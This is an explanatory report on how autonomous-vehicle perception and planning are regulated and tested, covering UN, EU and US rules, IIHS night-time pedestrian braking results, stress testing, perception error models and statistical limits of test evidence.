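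A Zoox vehicle drove into a smoke-covered fire scene in June 2026. The public record doesn't establish why, but the situation can illustrate how a developer would apply the standard.

ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* has developers look for weaknesses in the planning software, the sensors, and the actuators that steer and brake the vehicle. In smoke, a sensor weakness could be a filter that deletes the returning laser points, and a planning weakness could be software that treats a stretch of road without detections as clear. The triggering condition would be more specific than "smoke", such as smoke thick enough to hide a fire engine parked across the lane.

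The developers then judge whether the car's response is acceptable. Driving on at normal speed would not be acceptable, but stopping short of the smoke might be, although the car could block another fire engine coming up behind it.

If the response isn't acceptable, ISO gives developers several options, including modifying the system, restricting what it may do and handing over authority. Developers could modify the software so that deleted smoke points still count as a blocked view. They could also restrict the car from streets where the fire service has reported a fire, but this works only if the report arrives before the car does. A driverless car can hand over only to remote staff, who would be looking at the same smoky camera images. Adding a second camera of the same type wouldn't help either because, as the software company itemis points out, it would have the same weakness.

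The next step is testing, which the standard divides into separate stages for sensing, planning and actuation, followed by a test of the integrated system. For sensing, engineers could put a smoke machine between the lidar and a parked fire engine, and compare the software's estimate of its sensing range with the distance at which it detects the engine. For planning, they could give the software a sensing range of only 15 metres and check that it slows the car. To stop within that distance, with a one-second reaction time and braking at 7 metres per second squared, the car could go no faster than about 20 miles an hour. To test the integrated system, they would then drive the complete car up to the smoke.

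Finally, the developers look for scenarios they haven't thought of, such as dust from a demolition site or smoke lit by flashing lights at night. They take each new hazard through the process from the start.

This process suits the failures behind the recalls much better than a test with a patterned sticker would. But the method doesn't list which scenes to consider, so two companies can follow it and only one may think of smoke. The standard also leaves deliberate attacks to cybersecurity standards.

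### The UN rules and the safety case

On 24 June 2026, a UN forum on vehicle regulations adopted two matching sets of rules for automated driving systems. One is Regulation 185, for countries where an authority approves each type of vehicle before sale. The other is a global technical regulation that countries can write into their own law, including those where manufacturers certify their own vehicles.

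Regulation 185 is not yet in force. The United Nations (2026) notified member countries of it on 30 July, and it will count as adopted unless more than one-fifth of them object within six months. The secretary of the UN working party expects it to take effect in January 2027, according to CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars*.

The new rules contain few fixed driving tests. According to the session reports in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), Japan's representative told the forum that the rules rely more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring in service than on "strict test methods and pass/fail criteria". A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for its intended use. UNECE, the UN commission that publishes these rules, was more specific in an earlier regulation on automated lane keeping,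 whose annexes included track-test specifications and guidance on critical traffic scenarios.

Manufacturers do most of the testing under Regulation 185. They must explain how they chose their scenarios and show that simulation, track tests and road tests together give "reasonable coverage" of the operational design domain and its boundaries. Foretellix's *UNECE WP.29 R185 Requires Coverage* quotes these requirements, though the company has an interest in stressing them because it sells software for measuring coverage. Authorities can then check the evidence with their own mix of audits, simulations, track tests and road tests, according to All About Industries' *UN Adopts Regulations for Automated Vehicles*.

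A coverage figure depends heavily on which conditions the manufacturer lists. Four kinds of weather, three levels of light and five types of road make 60 combinations, and testing 54 of them gives 90% coverage. The figure is still 90% if the list omits smoke and coned-off lanes. An assessor has to notice such omissions, and could reject a safety case that ignored smoke and closed lanes because both are surely foreseeable in a city.

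The rules set no separate pass mark for perception. According to AUTOCRYPT's *The UN GTR for ADS*, they treat it as one part of the whole driving task, along with decisions and vehicle control. This makes sense for a system built as a single trained model, which may have no separate perception output to score. Japan has proposed examining whether such systems need their own rules, because it is hard to see how they reach decisions or to trace the cause of a crash.

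The rules distinguish nominal, critical and failure situations, but it is less clear which category covers degraded sensing. Foretellix describes a failure as a system fault, such as a broken sensor, and a camera blinded by glare isn't broken. A manufacturer that tested only faults could therefore leave out glare, unless it also treated glare as a foreseeable condition or as the edge of the operational design domain.

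Some of these gaps may close. In documents listed by GlobalAutoRegs (2026), the United Kingdom pointed out that Regulation 185 contains requirements with no matching assessment, and assessments with no matching requirement. Work on a second phase is under way, and the European Commission has listed testing provisions that need more attention.

Monitoring after approval could catch what the tests miss, if it measures the right things. The Commission tested two warning signs on an American dataset with 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. On a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than chance, distance to the vehicle ahead scored 0.883 at separating crashes from normal driving, and time left before a collision scored 0.832. But a car driving through an empty construction zone is far from other vehicles, so neither measure would flag it. Monitoring would have to count entries into closed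 lanes directly.

### European type approval and the smallest object

The European Union has had its own rules for fully automated vehicles since 2022. Approval authorities, or technical services working for them, assess each vehicle type against set requirements and scenarios. The European Commission also requires documentation from the manufacturer because it considers these systems too complex to judge by tests alone. The Commission's Joint Research Centre (2025) has published guidance on the tests that authorities run themselves.

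Manufacturers could at first register no more than 1,500 vehicles of each type a year. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) allowed unlimited numbers, but only for automated valet parking, in which a car parks itself at up to 30 kilometres an hour. The cap still applies to driverless taxis.

The valet-parking rules are unusually concrete. Testers place an object in the car's path behind a curve, at the top and bottom of ramps and in the middle of a parking space. They also move objects across its path, some hidden at first. The authority sets the pass criteria and can ask for more scenarios. These tests check perception only through the car's behaviour, so a car passes if it stops, whatever label its software gave the object.

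These tests are weaker because the manufacturer specifies the size of the test object. The regulation defines this "smallest relevant object" as the smallest vulnerable road user that the system "is able to detect and react to". If the software can't detect a crawling toddler, the manufacturer could in principle specify a larger child, and the car would pass. Another clause requires the car to avoid all collisions with road users in its path, including toddlers, so the standard test is easier than the requirement it checks. An authority could fix this by adding a scenario with a smaller dummy.

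The rules address temporary layouts by requiring a process for assessing planned changes to the parking area. A car must also come to a safe stop when it sustains "recognised damage", but this requirement doesn't cover a dirty lens that the software hasn't detected.

### The American framework

In the United States, no federal authority approves a car before sale. Manufacturers certify that their vehicles meet federal safety standards, many of which were written decades before driverless cars. No federal standard yet tests how well an automated system drives, but NHTSA began work on one in March 2026. The law firm Holland & Knight (2026) describes a three-year, $5 million partnership with an arm of the engineering body SAE to help develop it.

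In the meantime, NHTSA has some control through exemptions, which vehicles without a steering wheel or pedals usually need. Its *AV Framework Updates and Request for Comments on Interim Guidance* (July 2026) sets out a system in which the agency can change an exempted fleet's operating conditions over time. Zoox received an exemption on 30 July for 2,500 vehicles over two years, according to the Eno Center for Transportation's *Autonomous Vehicles Regulatory Landscape Update*. Its vehicle had entered the fire scene 40 days earlier. A driverless car with ordinary controls that meets the existing standards doesn't need an exemption, so these conditions don't apply to it.

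NHTSA also relies on crash reports. It received reports of 517 alleged crashes involving automated driving systems from June to December 2025. The reporting order also covers driver assistance, and NHTSA's follow-up under it had prompted seven recalls by July 2026. Crash reports are useful for finding problems that cause crashes, but they would not have revealed Waymo's 11 closed-lane entries in the autumn, which caused no crashes.

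As part of its revision of vehicle standards, NHTSA has proposed dropping the requirements for windscreen wipers and defrosters on automated vehicles without manual controls, because nobody needs to look through the glass to drive. But the cameras still need a clear view, and the existing standards don't require anyone to keep their lenses clean. Such a rule would fit naturally in the planned performance standard.

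The three sets of rules compare as follows:

| | UN Regulation 185 | EU type approval | US framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who tests | Mainly the manufacturer, with checks by the authority | The authority or its technical service, plus the manufacturer's evidence | The manufacturer, with no federal driving test yet |
| Separate perception test | No | Not in the valet-parking scenarios | No |
| Temporary road layouts | As foreseeable conditions | Valet parking needs a process for planned changes | Voluntary guidance on work zones planned |
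| Degraded sensing | Sensor faults explicitly, glare and smoke as foreseeable conditions | Valet parking requires a safe stop after recognised damage | No performance requirement yet |
| Deliberate attack | Left mainly to a separate cybersecurity regulation | Valet parking must protect information from outside the car | No guidance chapter named for it |

Official tests do not mostly use adversarial objects. Regulators treat attacks mainly as a cybersecurity issue, and a car could probably gain approval without being tested with a patterned sign. It would be more accurate to criticise the rules for leaving much of the choice of ordinary scenes to the manufacturer.

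### What cities want from NHTSA

In *A national AV framework must address the needs of cities* (2026), NACTO, an association of more than 100 North American cities and transit agencies, asks NHTSA to respond to problems that emergency crews have had, including their inability to move driverless cars quickly away from a scene. NACTO also wants the agency to set out what it expects of remote assistance.

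The association of state transport departments wants NHTSA to define what safety data companies must provide and when it would expand or restrict a fleet's operations, the AASHTO Journal reports. The transport unions' federation TTD (2026) is more critical and calls the agency's approach a "patchwork". It cites cars that drove into active construction zones and collided with emergency vehicles. Its members' jobs are at stake, but the recalls confirm its point about construction zones.

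NHTSA is responding to the complaint about emergency scenes partly by planning new guidance, with chapters on emergency responders, remote assistance and work zones. In July it also publicly called on developers to stop interfering with first responders. The guidance will be voluntary, and a final version is unlikely before the second half of 2027 because NHTSA's *Updating and Expanding Guidance on Safe Development and Deployment* leaves comments open for a year. The agency has also withdrawn a proposed programme under which companies would have volunteered safety information for publication. Venable's *The On-Ramp* (2026) reports that the agency withdrew it because it believes the new framework and the expanded exemption programme serve its aims better.

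NHTSA argues that conditions fixed for a vehicle's whole life are impractical because its software and the area where it drives keep changing. That is a good reason not to make limits permanent, but it isn't a reason to reject the states' request. The agency could keep its power to change the limits and still publish its criteria for doing so, such as how many times a fleet can enter closed lanes before NHTSA bars it from freeways. Companies would then know what to expect, and cities could tell when NHTSA had failed to act.

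### Reflective strips and the pedestrian dummy

Consumer tests are much more specific than any of these rules, but most examine driver assistance, not driverless cars. A person is driving, and automatic emergency braking applies the brakes if the driver fails to react. Euro NCAP, the European rating programme, uses standard adult and child dummies, and in one test a child dummy runs out from behind parked cars.

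IIHS, a research institute funded by American insurers, tested how a pedestrian's clothing affects automatic braking at night. Kidd and Spivey (2024), in *A case study of nighttime pedestrian automatic emergency braking performance*, drove three 2023 models at 40 kilometres an hour towards an adult dummy crossing the road at night. They dressed it in black, in white, in black with a reflective jacket, or in black with reflective strips on its limbs and joints. Light towers added 0, 10 or 20 lux, and in one further set-up the cars used high beams.

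| Car | Trials ending in a collision | Speed reduction, black clothing, low beams, no road lighting | Speed reduction, black clothing, high beams, no road lighting | Response to reflective strips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honda CR-V | 84% | 0% | 40% | Did not slow |
| Mazda CX-5 | 88% | 30% | 68% | Did not slow |
| Subaru Forester | 2% | 100% | 100% | Stopped in all but one run |

The results with the strips are the most worrying. People put them on their arms and legs because drivers quickly recognise the moving pattern as a person, and road workers wear reflective material for the same reason. Kidd told Carrier Management (2025) that the moving strips "probably confounded" the sensors. The Forester's only collision also involved the strips, under 10 lux of lighting, though the car had slowed by more than 80%.

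Ordinary clothing therefore had an effect that people usually associate with computed adversarial patterns. The Forester's results are also strong evidence that the task was possible. However, the study covers only three models and doesn't establish why two of them failed. Kidd and Spivey suggest that the hardware may be inadequate or the detection software too brittle to cope with changes in appearance. The results are weak evidence of how a driverless taxi with lidar would perform.

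A test using a standard dummy in one outfit would have missed the problem with the strips, though it would still have been a good test of other things, such as whether a car can stop for a person in dark clothes. Kidd and Spivey cite earlier research which found that pedestrian braking reduces crashes in daylight but not at night, so a daytime test with an easily visible dummy would be especially misleading. NACTO (2026) has asked NHTSA to add darkness and bad weather to a proposed consumer test of automatic braking in reverse.

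In that proposed test, a car that has stopped may not release its brakes until the dummy is out of its path or the driver deliberately overrides them. This rule could be useful in other tests. Cruise's taxi would probably have failed a forward-driving test that applied it with a dummy under the car.

### Fixed tests and cars built to pass them

Fixed tests have the advantage that anyone can repeat them. Kidd and Spivey could distinguish the Forester's performance from that of the other two cars only because all three approached the same dummy at the same speed under the same lights. American law also favours such tests, because a federal standard must be objective and its test procedures must let manufacturers make sure that their vehicles comply. A phrase like "reasonable coverage" would be hard to fit into such a standard, because two assessors could disagree about the same evidence.

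The drawback is that developers know the tests in advance and can tune their vehicles to them. In 2016, IIHS took seven small SUVs with its top rating for a narrow frontal impact on the driver's side and crashed them on the passenger's side. Only one did well enough to earn the same rating there. Perception software may be even easier to tune, because developers can train it on the test itself. A mild example is the camera-and-lidar detector that was trained on artificial rain before its rain test.

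Testers can reduce the problem by publishing the range of conditions and drawing the exact values at random. Suppose a car handles every scene on a published list but fails in 10% of the possible variations in clothing, lighting and speed. The published list would never reveal this. The chance that 20 random variations would include at least one failure is

1 − 0.9²⁰ ≈ 88%

But the result then depends partly on luck. A better car that fails in only 1% of variations would still have an 18% chance of at least one failure in 20 runs. If the tester allows one failure in 20, the better car fails the test only about 2% of the time, but the chance of catching the worse car drops to 61%. More runs would separate the two cars more reliably but would cost more. Testers could save each failing scene and repeat it exactly, so results from randomly selected scenes could still be checked.

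The European valet-parking rules already let the authority add scenarios to the published list. Random variation can only change what someone thought to vary, so a pedestrian test with a thousand combinations of clothing and lighting would not reveal that a car drives into closed lanes.

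## Test methods aimed at the failures seen on the road

Random variation can reveal a rare failure, but most of the runs go to scenes that the car handles easily. Researchers have developed more direct methods, which differ in what testers feed to the software and in how much a good result proves:

| Method | What goes in | What testers measure | What a pass means |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive stress testing | A recorded drive, plus disturbances chosen by a search | Whether tracking or prediction goes badly wrong | The search found no failure in the time it had |
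| Perception error model | The true list of objects, with realistic mistakes added | What the planner does | The planner copes with mistakes of that kind |
| Timing test | Crowded or noisy scenes | Delays and lost frames | The software keeps up with such scenes on that computer |
| Incident replay | A recording of a real failure | Whether new software responds correctly and in time | The new software handles that incident |
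| Rare-scene dataset | Labelled recordings of unusual objects or roadworks | The share that the software gets right | The software recognises most of the examples, though the car may still drive badly |

### Searching for the most likely failure

Adaptive stress testing looks for the most likely way a system can fail. *How Do We Fail?* (Delecki, Itkina and colleagues, 2022) used it to study lidar in rain. The researchers added simulated rain to 123 clear-weather drives of 20 seconds each from nuScenes, a public collection of recordings. The simulated raindrops delete some laser points, shift others and create false ones where a pulse bounces off a drop.

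The team counted a tracking failure if the software lost track of a vehicle or placed it more than 2 metres from its true position. They counted a prediction failure if none of the five paths the software rated most likely for a vehicle ended within 15 metres of where the vehicle went.

At each step of a recording, the search picks a random sample of rain, runs the software on it and receives a reward:

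- 0 if the software has failed
- log(probability of the rain sample) if it hasn't failed and the recording continues
- a large penalty if the recording ends without a failure

The logarithm of a probability is negative, so an unlikely sample lowers the total more than a likely one. Adding logarithms is equivalent to multiplying probabilities, so the sequence of samples with the highest total is the most probable one that ends in a failure. The search treats the software as a black box.

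In a simpler demonstration, the search could only delete laser points from one car, and each point had a 10% chance of disappearing. Each extra deletion makes the event nine times less likely, because it replaces a factor of 0.9 with 0.1. The search turned the car's estimated heading by almost 180 degrees by deleting 15 points at a single moment. A conventional attack, which deletes the points that most affect the detector's output, removed 112. The calculation assumes that points disappear independently, but spray probably removes neighbouring points together, so a loss of 15 may be more common than calculated.

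In heavy simulated rain, the search found failures in 51.2% of the drives, against 25.1% for the same number of random tries. In lighter rain, the figures were 31.7% and 22.1%. The conventional attack found failures in 69.1% of the drives, but no prediction failures. In one drive, a neighbouring car pulled away straight ahead, but the rain made the software predict that the car would cut in. A real vehicle might have braked hard unnecessarily, though the team didn't run a planner to check.

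The search took about 90 minutes per drive on a desktop computer, or nearly eight days for all 123. The failures it found are likely once rain is falling at the chosen rate, but the calculation doesn't account for how often such rain occurs.

### Realistic mistakes for the planner

A perception error model replaces the sensors and detection software in a simulation. It takes the simulator's true list of objects, adds mistakes and passes the result to the planner:

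perceived world = true world + error

In *Modeling Perception Errors Towards Robust Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles*, Piazzoni, Slavik and colleagues (2020) applied this to Apollo. In one test, Apollo followed another car while the model randomly removed that car from the list and put it back. The team varied the share of time the car was on the list and the average length of the gaps, and ran each set-up at least 30 times.

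Collisions became rarer as the share rose to about 75%, but raising it further made no difference. The length of the gaps in detection mattered much more. At 15 metres a second, a vehicle that misses detections for a total of 2 seconds travels 30 metres without detecting the car ahead if the gap is continuous, but only 3 metres at a time if the misses are split into ten gaps of 0.2 seconds.

Another test recreated the fault behind the Tempe crash. Apollo received a pedestrian's correct position in every frame, but the model made the tracker drop the pedestrian's track at random. As the probability of a drop approached one half, Apollo could no longer estimate the pedestrian's speed, didn't predict the crossing and didn't brake. Piazzoni and colleagues built the test after reading the crash report, so it shows that the method can expose such a fault, but not that anyone would have thought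 to test for it before the crash.

The method also separates planning faults from perception faults. When a pedestrian stood still in the middle of the road, Apollo failed even with perfect information.

Piazzoni and colleagues designed their errors by hand, but others train a model to reproduce a real detector's mistakes. In *A Step Towards Efficient Evaluation of Complex Perception Tasks in Simulation* (2021), Sadeghi, Rogers and colleagues did this for two lidar detectors and cut the computing time by a factor of 20. Their model can miss or misplace an object but can't add one that isn't there, so a planner that brakes for phantom objects would still pass the test.

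In *EMPERROR*, Hanselmann, Doll and colleagues (2024) added false objects and errors that affect several neighbouring objects at once. They imitated three camera-based detectors, then searched for the most harmful errors within each detector's normal range. For one detector, the share of scenes in which the planned path led to a collision rose from 3.36% to 6.20%, an increase of 85%. With a tighter limit on how unusual the errors could be, the increase was still 20% to 33%, depending on the detector.

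The errors that caused collisions were no larger overall than a real detector's. But the planner was a simple one built for the study, and the team checked its three-second plans against recordings, in which other drivers can't react.

### Near-perfect scores and a collision

Developers usually judge a detector by a score that combines how many objects it finds with how accurately it places them. Sadeghi, Lord and colleagues (2023), in *Attacking Motion Planners Using Adversarial Perception Errors*, looked for errors that barely lower this score but still make a planner break a driving rule, such as the rule against hitting another vehicle. Their search has three steps:

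1. Hide each vehicle from the planner for the whole drive, and note which hidden vehicles it hits.
2. Shorten the time for which such a vehicle is hidden until the planner only just hits it.
3. Restore detections at random and add small errors in position and angle, keeping a change only if the score rises and the collision still happens.

In a left turn across traffic, the search ended with an error sequence that had 1 missed detection out of 390 and an average position error of 6 centimetres. It scored 0.98 out of 1, but the car still crashed. Most of the error sequences found by the search scored higher than 99% of the real detector's results on recorded drives. In the stop sign experiments, by contrast, the car had still stopped despite many missed detections.

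Some driving tasks were harder to disrupt. When the car only had to follow another vehicle in its lane, the highest-scoring errors that caused a collision scored 0.81 and included about 31% missed detections.

The experiment doesn't establish how often such errors would occur on a road. Under an error model trained on the real detector, they were fairly likely. But when Sadeghi and colleagues made small random changes to the errors, many of the collisions disappeared. Each harmful sequence therefore seems to occupy a small region among many harmless ones, and the team had no way to add up the probabilities of all these regions. The experiment is still good evidence that a high score doesn't guarantee safe driving.

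### Crowded streets and late results

In 2025, Pham, Costa and colleagues, in *ADPerf*, measured how long Apollo 7.0 took to find objects in lidar data. The average was 116 milliseconds, and the delay grew with the number of objects, roughly as

delay in milliseconds = 101 + 0.79 × number of detected objects

By this formula, a street with 20 objects takes 117 milliseconds to process and one with 60 takes 148. Apollo's lidar normally delivers a new scan every 100 milliseconds. When the software falls behind, it takes the newest scan and discards any others that are waiting. With recordings that delivered 20 scans a second, twice the normal rate, Apollo discarded 52.7% of the scans.

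Sun and colleagues suspected that an overload had caused Apollo's stuck green lights, although they measured average delays under 100 milliseconds. Pham and colleagues found longer delays in the same version of Apollo with a newer graphics card. Their result makes an overload more plausible, but they measured lidar detection, not the traffic-light software.

The tool ADPerf makes scenes harder by adding stray points beside objects, copying objects or moving them closer together. Extra objects slowed the detector used in Autoware by 11.5 milliseconds on average but hardly affected the one used in Apollo, which was more sensitive to stray points.

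The team also tested the whole of Autoware in a simulator. In the original scene, the car changed lanes and reached its destination in 30 seconds. After the team added four vehicles to the neighbouring lane, the car stopped and never finished the trip. The share of scans that took more than 100 milliseconds rose from 13.8% to 23%.

Pham and colleagues explain that Autoware's tracker deletes an object that it hasn't detected for more than a second. If the object reappears, the tracker has no history for it, so the software predicts its path badly and keeps replanning. Uber's software also lost an object's history, though for a different reason.

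This explanation needs long runs of lost scans. At ten scans a second, the tracker would have to miss about ten in a row. If each scan had an independent 23% chance of being lost, the probability of that would be

0.23¹⁰ ≈ 0.0000004

So the losses must have been heavily clustered, or something else contributed. The team describes only one such scene in detail. It is an ordinary scene, but standard recordings contain few like it. Apollo detected more than 50 objects in less than 0.3% of nearly 300,000 nuScenes scans.

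### Replayed incidents and rare scenes

Replaying an incident is the most direct way to check a repair, as Uber did with the data from the Tempe crash. But if the new software brakes at 6 metres per second squared, after two seconds the car should be 12 metres behind the place where the recorded images were taken, so the images no longer match its position. Testers can avoid this mismatch by rebuilding the incident in a simulator, which generates the view from wherever the car is.

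Recorded and reconstructed test cases are both common. Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues (2026), in *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing*, surveyed 235 studies of the difference between simulated and real tests. They found recorded or replayed cases in 63 studies and cases reconstructed from the real world in 73, with some studies using both.

Rebuilding an incident also lets testers change one thing at a time. To find out why Waymo's cars drove between cones in May 2026, testers could run the same closure with and without the other hazard the cars may have been avoiding. If the car entered only when the hazard was there, the likely cause would be that it put avoiding the hazard ahead of staying out of the closure. If it entered both times, testers would first check whether it had recognised the closure. They could then vary the cone spacing, light and traffic to see whether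 a fix worked beyond the original scene.

Datasets of rare objects and roadworks cover more situations with less work on each. Testers run the software on labelled recordings and count how often its answer matches the label. For closed lanes, the labels have to show which lane is closed as well as where the cones are. The roadworks scenarios in *WZPlanner* test the driving itself, so they are more relevant to this failure.

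In *Anticipatory Thinking Challenges in Open Worlds*, Amos-Binks, Dannenhauer and Gilpin (2023) point out that collections of difficult examples take a lot of work to assemble and then stay the same. They propose starting from objects that cars have mislabelled on the road and using a generative model to create variants, such as faded stop signs or misleading shadows. The model could also combine ordinary objects into rare scenes. In one example, a truck carries traffic lights, and the detector labels everything correctly, but the car must not stop for the lights. They didn't test the proposal.

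Generated scenes are now a serious research area, but testing with them is still difficult. *Generative AI for Autonomous Driving* (2025), a review, finds that most planners based on generative models have been evaluated against recordings, partly because realistic simulators that respond to the car and run at large scale are scarce. For *In the Driver's Seat* (2026), researchers asked people at several companies how they test. Participants discussed using world models, which learn to generate how a scene develops, to represent richer interactions. The study concludes that new simulation techniques can narrow the gap between simulation and reality but can't yet close it.

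### Weighting failures by exposure

These methods can produce more failures than a company has time to repair. One way to rank them is to estimate how much each condition adds to the total risk:

risk = sum over all conditions of (exposure × chance of misjudgement × chance of harm)

The chance of harm here means the chance that a misjudgement injures someone. The numbers below are invented. They compare a patterned patch that nearly always fools the car with a closed lane that the car usually handles well:

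| | Rare patch | Closed lane |
|---|---|---|
| Encounters per million miles | 0.001 | 200 |
| Chance of misjudgement | 90% | 0.5% |
| Chance of harm after a misjudgement | 50% | 2% |
| Harmful events per million miles | 0.00045 | 0.02 |

For a fleet that drives 100 million miles a year, the patch would cause 0.045 harmful events a year and the closed lane would cause 2, about 44 times as many, even though the car is 180 times as likely to misjudge the patch. A benchmark that gave each condition one test would wrongly rank the patch as the greater risk.

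The calculation no longer holds if someone places the patch on purpose. Two attackers a year might each put one on a street that the fleet uses heavily and leave it there until a car crashes. At these rates, each would very probably succeed within a few passing cars, so the patch would also cause about 2 harmful events a year. Its rarity in past traffic could not be used to predict this, because the attackers decide where and when cars encounter it.

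Attackers also choose which weakness to exploit. If ten patches are equally rare and equally effective, making the perception system resist nine of them removes 90% of the risk from chance encounters, but an attacker who knows about the tenth can still use it. For deliberate attacks, testers therefore need to estimate how many people will try and how well their best available method works. The tests on commercial cars suggest that most published patches succeed far less than 90% of the time.

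### Three divided by the number of trials

The sum needs a chance of misjudgement for each condition, and a clean test record gives only an upper limit. If the true chance of failure is p, the chance of n independent trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. The upper 95% bound is the value of p for which this chance is only 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

By what statisticians call the rule of three, the true failure rate could still be about 3% after 100 trials without a failure. For example, Sadeghi and colleagues adjusted a driving system until it had no collisions in 100 random samples of perception errors per scenario. The search they used in their attack then found collisions in all five scenarios.

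For rare conditions, the rule demands an enormous amount of driving. These examples again use invented exposures:

| Condition | How often a car meets it | Claim to support | Encounters needed without a failure | Miles needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closed lane | Every 5,000 miles | Fails less than once in 200 | 600 | 3 million |
| Closed lane | Every 5,000 miles | Fails less than once in 10,000 | 30,000 | 150 million |
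| Thick smoke across the road | Every 10 million miles | Fails less than once in 100 | 300 | 3 billion |

A single failure raises the bound to about 4.7/n, so the company would need over 50% more driving to establish the same bound as with no failures. A software change may also mean collecting new evidence, as the 2026 survey points out.

Simulation can supply thousands of encounters overnight, but they usually aren't independent. Suppose testers rebuild 30 lane closures and run each one 100 times without a failure. Treating the 3,000 runs as independent gives an upper bound of 0.1%. But suppose the car always fails at a particular kind of closure, for example one on a sharp bend, and 5% of real closures are of this kind. The chance that none of the 30 is on a sharp bend is

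0.95³⁰ ≈ 21%

In that case, the testers would see 3,000 successes from a car that fails at one closure in 20. The number of different closures matters much more here than the number of runs. Encounters on real roads can also overlap, as when seven Waymo cars entered Bay Area roadworks on the same day.

### Simulated failures and real sensors

Even with enough independent scenes, the bound applies only to the simulated car. A simulator can create false confidence by being too easy, or false alarms by being wrong in other ways. Lambertenghi, Flores Valdez and Stocco (2025), in *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems*, found both problems. They drove a small car with a camera and a depth sensor around indoor tracks with obstacles, and repeated the drives in a simulated copy. They also tried mixed reality, in which the real car drives while software inserts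 virtual objects into its live sensor data.

| Driving system and scene | Failures in reality | Failures in simulation | Failures in mixed reality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Depth sensor, difficult obstacles | 4 of 8 | 0 of 8 | 4 of 8 |
| Camera, difficult obstacles | 0 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Camera, unfamiliar room | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 3 of 3 |

For the system with the depth sensor, the team traced the difference to perception. When they gave the planner the true positions of the obstacles, it succeeded in all eight runs both in reality and in simulation. The simulator represented the driving well enough but made the obstacles too easy to detect.

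This also shows the limits of the rule of three. With 0 failures in 8 simulator runs, the exact upper limit on the failure rate is about 31%, a little lower than 3/n. That limit was correct for the simulator but misleading about the real car, which failed in half of its runs.

Mixed reality did much better, matching the real number of failures in every row. In the runs with the depth sensor, the collisions also happened at the same place. Mixed reality could be useful for testing cars around roadworks, because testers could insert virtual cones into a real car's view on an empty track. But the experiment used a toy-sized car and only a few runs per scene, so it is weak evidence about full-size vehicles in traffic.

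Professional testers who took part in *In the Driver's Seat* similarly said that a simulation can be good enough for testing planning but unsuitable for testing perception. Some named lighting, shadows and sensor behaviour as costly or difficult to reproduce. Only 34 of the 235 studies in the 2026 survey reported safety outcomes such as collisions, which matter most. Many of the others compared simulated and real images or speeds, which can match closely even if the simulated car stops and the real one doesn't.

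Perception error models avoid part of this problem because they can learn from a detector's mistakes on real recordings, but they depend on what those recordings contain. A model trained on recordings without smoke has no basis for predicting what the detector would do in smoke.

### Conditions missing from the list

Amos-Binks and colleagues raise the more basic objection that nobody can list in advance all the circumstances a car will meet. The risk sum covers only listed conditions, so a missing one counts as zero however dangerous it is. A search doesn't solve this, because a search that varies only rain will never test the car in smoke.

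The proposal to build tests from objects that cars have already mislabelled would keep the list of tests growing, but engineers could test for each new problem only after a car had encountered it on the road. This is acceptable if the first encounter ends with a car stopped at the kerb, but much less so if it ends in a death, as the crash in Tempe did.

A company can at least estimate how incomplete its list is. The Good–Turing estimate, which biologists use to judge how many species they haven't yet seen, gives

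chance that the next misjudgement is of a new kind ≈ kinds seen exactly once / all misjudgements recorded

If a fleet has recorded 200 misjudgements and 30 of them are each the only one of their kind, the chance that the next misjudgement will be of a new kind is about 15%. If that chance stays high as the fleet drives further, the list of known kinds is still far from complete. The estimate depends on how finely engineers divide misjudgements into kinds. It also assumes that future driving will resemble past driving, so a move to a new city or onto freeways would make it unreliable. It counts only the misjudgements that someone noticed.
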